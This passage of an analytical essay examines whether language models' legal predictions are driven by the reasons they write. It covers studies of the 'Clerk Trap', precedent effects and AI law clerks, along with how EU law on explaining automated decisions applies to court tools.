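Hu and colleagues conclude that language models don't use the issues unless a procedure forces them to go through the issues in order. That fits the three older models, but Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro improved by about five points when they were only given the issues. For Gemini 3 Pro, the step-by-step procedure then added less than two points. The weakness may therefore already be disappearing in newer models.

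The gains also look smaller when measured by accuracy, the share of correct predictions. With the step-by-step procedure, GPT-4o's averaged F1 rose by twelve points, but its accuracy fell slightly, from 81.9% to 80.6%. The two measures can differ because averaged F1 weights all three outcomes equally, although about 70% of the cases ended with the court accepting some of the claims.

Hu and colleagues call this failure the "Clerk Trap", because a model given the issues tends to summarise both sides' positions instead of deciding between them. They found it mainly when models had to establish the facts from the evidence and the court debate. In a dispute over a traffic accident, the court found medical costs of 112,251.53 yuan. When the model wasn't given the issues, it stated as fact that the costs were 112,361.53 yuan. When it was given them, it wrote that the plaintiff claimed this sum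 and that the defendant wanted part of it deducted. Hu and colleagues count the first answer as more like a judge's, but it adopts the plaintiff's incorrect figure. The second answer leaves the question open, which is a fault in a judgment but more useful to someone checking the model's work.

The wording of the issues may also leak hints of the result. Hu and colleagues say that the judge and the parties settle the issues before the court debate, but they instruct the program to extract them mainly from the part of the judgment where the court explains its decision. When GPT-4o had to identify the issues itself, its written findings and reasons matched the court's less closely. That may be because the court's issues were better, or because they hinted at the result.

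Having the model assess the issues one by one could bring its written explanation closer to its actual reasons, because its earlier assessments are in its context when it predicts the outcome. But the final prompt also refers to the case information, so the model can predict the outcome without using those assessments. To test whether it uses them, a researcher could reverse one assessment, such as whether the payment was a loan, and see whether the predicted outcome changes. Hu and colleagues did not run this test.

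### Precedents that push the wrong way

Changing the past cases in a model's prompt is a more direct way to test what influences it. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested this on six Claude and GPT models that had to approve or deny requests. Some prompts included unlabelled past cases whose facts called for approval, and others included unlabelled cases whose facts called for denial. All six models approved less often when the prompt included the cases that called for approval.

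Under the result model, a past case with no recorded outcome cannot force any result, so it should not affect the decision. Yet the strong past case made approval less likely, perhaps because the request looked weaker beside it. An explanation that cited that case as support for an approval would sound like ordinary reasoning from precedent, even though the case had the opposite effect.

The same approach could connect the signals inside a model with the arguments it writes. A researcher could ask an open model to predict the winner of Bribed and explain why, then suppress the feature that best detects bribery and ask again. If the prediction depends on bribery, the plaintiff's predicted chances should fall and the explanation should no longer mention it. If the explanation no longer mentioned bribery but the prediction stayed the same, the model's original explanation would have cited a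 factor that its prediction did not depend on. So far, the experiments show that models carry information about factors and can use them in arguments, though the 2025 models often did so badly. The experiments have not shown that the models' predictions depend on the factors they cite.

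## Whether a judge may rely on an explained prediction

A judge who learns that most courts would find for the plaintiff still hasn't learned why this plaintiff should win. Those courts might all miss a sound legal reason to find for the defendant, and the forecast would still be accurate. Because a factor explanation accompanies the forecast and reads like a legal reason, a judge can easily mistake the forecast for a reason to decide the same way.

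### What a prediction tells the judge

Bex and Prakken (2021), in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, start from a good reason for a judge to be interested in predictions. Judges have always looked at what their colleagues decide in similar cases. If nearly all of them would decide a case the same way, that is presumably the right decision. A predictor would therefore be useful if it gave the judge

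Pr(X | "X"),

the probability that an arbitrary competent judge would reach decision X in this case, given that the program predicts X.

Inferring this probability from the program's success rate on test cases takes two steps. The first is to extend the success rate to future cases, which requires that judges keep deciding on the same grounds, that the mix of cases stays the same, and that the program got its test cases right for the right reasons. The last condition can easily fail, as it did with the networks that ignored age and distance in the hospital benefit cases.

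The second step applies the program's success rate on future cases in general to the case in court. Bex and Prakken think this almost never works, because what the judge knows from the file makes the general figure unreliable for that case. Suppose that 60 of every 100 cases are clear and the program always gets them right, while the other 40 are hard and it gets half of them right. Its success rate is 80%, but in a hard case its prediction is no better than a coin toss. The judge has to study the case to find out which kind it is, after which she can ignore the prediction.

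Bex and Prakken argue that a program's confidence in a particular prediction does not solve this problem, because a program can be confident and wrong. This point is weaker than the rest of their argument, since researchers can measure how reliable the confidence is. Lera and colleagues' program, for example, was nearly always right when its confidence was very high. But its confidence was rarely that high, and the judge would still have information about the case that the program lacked.

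A judge decides a case, whereas a predictor forecasts the decision and succeeds if the forecast is correct, even when the decision is legally wrong. Bex and Prakken therefore reject the comparison that supporters of predictors sometimes make with programs that recognise skin cancer, which doctors should consult if the programs outperform them. The doctor and the cancer program do the same task, and examination under a microscope can show which of them was right.

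Requiring every judge to follow the same prediction program would not make courts consistent in a useful way. Any two judges would decide a given case identically, and the program's accuracy would rise to 100% even if its predictions were legally wrong. Treating similar cases alike is a different aim, and a prediction without an explanation does not show which cases the program treated as similar.

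The argument shows that a judge should not adopt the program's success rate as her own estimate, but it does not quite show that the prediction is worthless to her. She may have overlooked something in the file, and disagreement with a generally accurate program could be a reason to read it again. However, a prediction without an explanation gives her no idea what to look for, and she may defer to the program instead. In *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Bex and Prakken accept that following predictors might reduce errors in the long run, given major technical advances. Lawyers would then have to decide whether fewer errors overall matter more than justice in the individual case.

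### What a factor explanation adds

Suppose a judge is hearing Bribed, and a program predicts that the plaintiff will win. The explanation cites Deceived and relies on the debate model's assumption that a plaintiff is no worse off if others can reverse-engineer the product than if they can obtain the information elsewhere.

The judge can check all of this. The file describes the security measures, the judgment in Deceived gives the court's holding, and the comparison between the two weaknesses is a legal question she is competent to answer. If she agrees on every point, she can use the argument in her own judgment without mentioning the program. An argument's source does not affect whether it is sound. Judges constantly take arguments from the parties' lawyers, even though those lawyers are paid to favour one side.

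But the parties' lawyers argue against each other. The debate model searches for reasons only after the predictor has picked a winner. In Bribed, it can produce an argument for the opposite outcome that is nearly as good, yet the judge sees only one of the two debates. Finding an argument for the plaintiff is therefore no evidence that the plaintiff should win. The judge may also scrutinise the argument less than a lawyer's brief, because it comes from an apparently neutral source with an impressive success rate.

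A factor explanation gives the judge a reason alongside the prediction, but the prediction itself is still not a reason. She can test the reason by asking whether she would accept it if the program had predicted nothing. If she would, the prediction adds nothing to her justification, and if she would not, the prediction cannot make up for what is missing. Even where a settled line of decisions is itself a legal reason, she would cite those decisions, not the prediction.

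Bex and Prakken similarly think a judge should use the program's legal explanation as she would a book or a colleague's advice, and ignore that a statistically successful program predicted the outcome. They also want studies with real users to test whether such explanations improve decisions. In 2021 they could dismiss text-based predictors because those programs gave no legal reasons. Language models now write legal reasons for almost any outcome, so a judge can no longer use the presence of reasons to tell a useful tool from a useless one.

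### The court's duty to give reasons

The right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights includes a right to a reasoned judgment. In *García Ruiz v. Spain* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights held that courts must adequately state the reasons for their decisions, though they need not answer every argument in detail. Under this duty, a judge must justify the result, but she does not have to report what first inclined her towards the plaintiff, even if it was a program's forecast.

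The duty falls on the judge, so it applies even when a tool only advises her. She could not satisfy it by writing that a program expects most courts to find for the plaintiff. It is less clear how far she may copy the program's reasons. The human rights court lets appeal courts adopt a lower court's reasons, but in *Helle v. Finland* (1997) it required them to address the essential issues themselves, not merely endorse the earlier findings. If the same standard applies to a program's draft, the judge in Bribed could use the program's argument about reverse engineering only after considering what the parties had said about it.

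### The EU right to an explanation of automated decisions

EU data protection law has a different requirement, and the leading ruling on it is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. The Austrian court suspected that this answer did not describe the assessment that had led to the refusal.

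The Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the customer's position a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result may be enough. Giving her the algorithm or a description of every step is not, because she could not understand either. If the firm thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see.

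This right requires an explanation of the procedure. The ruling also mentions an explanation of the result, meaning how the procedure led to this result for this person, so that she can contest it. A firm could satisfy this duty by accurately explaining how it used an unfair scoring method. A legally convincing argument for the refusal would not satisfy it if the program had relied on something else.

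Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, argue that explanations in the form of arguments are the best way to meet both technical and legal demands for transparency. That is plausible for the law on contesting decisions, since an argument gives people something to answer. But the debate model would fail the test of describing the principles actually applied, because it takes only the winner from the predictor. Prajescu and Confalonieri give the example of a model that the Dutch tax authorities used to look for fraud in childcare benefits, which was about twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality. A debate built only from the legally relevant facts of a family's claim could have defended the suspicion without mentioning nationality.

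The ruling applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so it does not normally cover a tool that advises a judge. It may cover one that the judge always follows. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court of Justice treated a credit score as itself an automated decision where a company relied heavily on it in deciding whether to contract with someone. A litigant could make the same argument about a predictor, though that case concerned contracts, not courts. The right also belongs only to natural persons, so a company such as Sierracin could not use it to learn how a program had assessed its case.

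### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies to advisory tools. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, points out that the article covers decisions in which a human takes part. It applies when someone bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III's list of high-risk systems includes tools that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. A predictor that a court consults on the merits would ordinarily qualify, but one that a law firm uses to choose its clients would not fall under that entry.

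Article 86 lets the person affected ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision, so it calls for some of both kinds of explanation. A court might have to disclose that the judge saw a prediction before deciding and adopted the program's argument on secrecy. This is less than the GDPR requires, because it covers the tool's part in the decision and not necessarily how the tool works. The main elements of the decision would presumably overlap with the reasons in the judgment, but explaining them does not show that they are legally right.

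Formally, this right, set out in Article 86 of the AI Act, has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some parts of the Act in July 2026, but not Article 86. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* confirms the general date.

But Article 86 probably does not help litigants yet. The rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk has been postponed and applies only from 2 December 2027. Until then, it seems that no court tool legally counts as high-risk under Annex III, so Article 86 does not cover any of them. This reading is inferred from the two dates, and a court might disagree. Tools intended for public authorities and already in use before December 2027 need not comply until 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly.

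### An experiment with AI law clerks

Courts have begun to use language models as clerks that draft decisions for a judge to check. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) mention judges in Shenzhen, a tool in Israel, and German systems for claims by airline passengers and buyers of diesel cars. They worry that political bias could enter the drafts unnoticed, or that the parties could manipulate the model. There are similar worries about human judges, and one safeguard is that judges must justify their decisions by established legal doctrine. The paper reports an experiment testing whether doctrine also constrains language models.

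Engel and colleagues used 13 cases on freedom of assembly from the European Court of Human Rights. Seven models, counting two settings of GPT-5 separately, received the summary of each case that the court's staff had prepared before the judgment. They had to say whether the state had violated the right and write the court's reasoning. Each model did this three times under six conditions:

1. The model received only the facts.
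2. It also received an outline of the doctrine, with the questions the court asks at each step.
3. Instead of the outline, it received relevant passages from the court's own guide to its case law.
4. It received material from a graph linking each step of the doctrine to questions and precedents.
5. It received both the passages and the graph material, side by side.
6. GPT-5 first combined the passages and the graph material into a plan for analysing the case.

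The next table shows the results. Two of the models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, finished training before the court decided any of the cases, so they could not have memorised the outcomes. The last column gives a score from 0 to 1 for the written answer, based mostly on grades from other language models.

| Condition | Correct outcomes, all models | Correct outcomes, two older models | Quality of the answer |
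|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 73% | 71% | 0.64 |
| Outline of doctrine | 75% | 77% | 0.64 |
| Passages from the guide | 80% | 100% | 0.68 |
| Graph | 87% | 90% | 0.71 |
| Passages and graph | 90% | 100% | 0.71 |
| Combined plan | 96% | 92% | 0.78 |

(The paper's headline measure, a composite score, makes the last four conditions look better than this. By its stated formula it should equal the score in the last column when a model retrieves nothing, but the printed values are a quarter lower.)

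Engel and colleagues conclude that doctrine has a strong guiding effect and that all their interventions matter, but their figures support a narrower conclusion. Instructing a model to reason through the steps of the doctrine raised accuracy by a statistically insignificant two percentage points and did not improve the reasoning. The improvement came from giving the models material about the court's earlier decisions, though this did not always help. With passages from the guide, GPT-5 at its higher setting fell from 85% to 54%.

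Some of the improvement may also come from leaked answers. The guide dates from 2025, so if it discusses any of the 13 cases, a search could give the model the result. GPT-5, which wrote the combined plans, finished training about a year after GPT-4o, and its training data may include some of the judgments. The starting point of 73% is also unimpressive, since always answering "violation" would have scored slightly higher in Raina and colleagues' freedom of expression cases.

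The experiment also does not test resistance to manipulation, the worry that prompted it. Nobody gave the models slanted submissions or tried to push them towards one side, so the results show only agreement with the court. They cannot isolate the effect of the duty to give reasons either, because the models had to write legal reasoning in every condition, including the first. The prompts also required the conclusion before the reasoning. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ran without a separate thinking stage, therefore gave an outcome before writing any reasons for it, as the debate model does.

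Good reasoning in such a draft gives a judge little assurance that its outcome is correct, because the two were only weakly associated. When one correct and one incorrect answer were picked at random, the correct one had the higher composite score only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Part of that small advantage arises because the retrieved material raised both accuracy and the scores. When the models had passages from the guide, higher-scoring answers were, if anything, slightly less likely to be correct.
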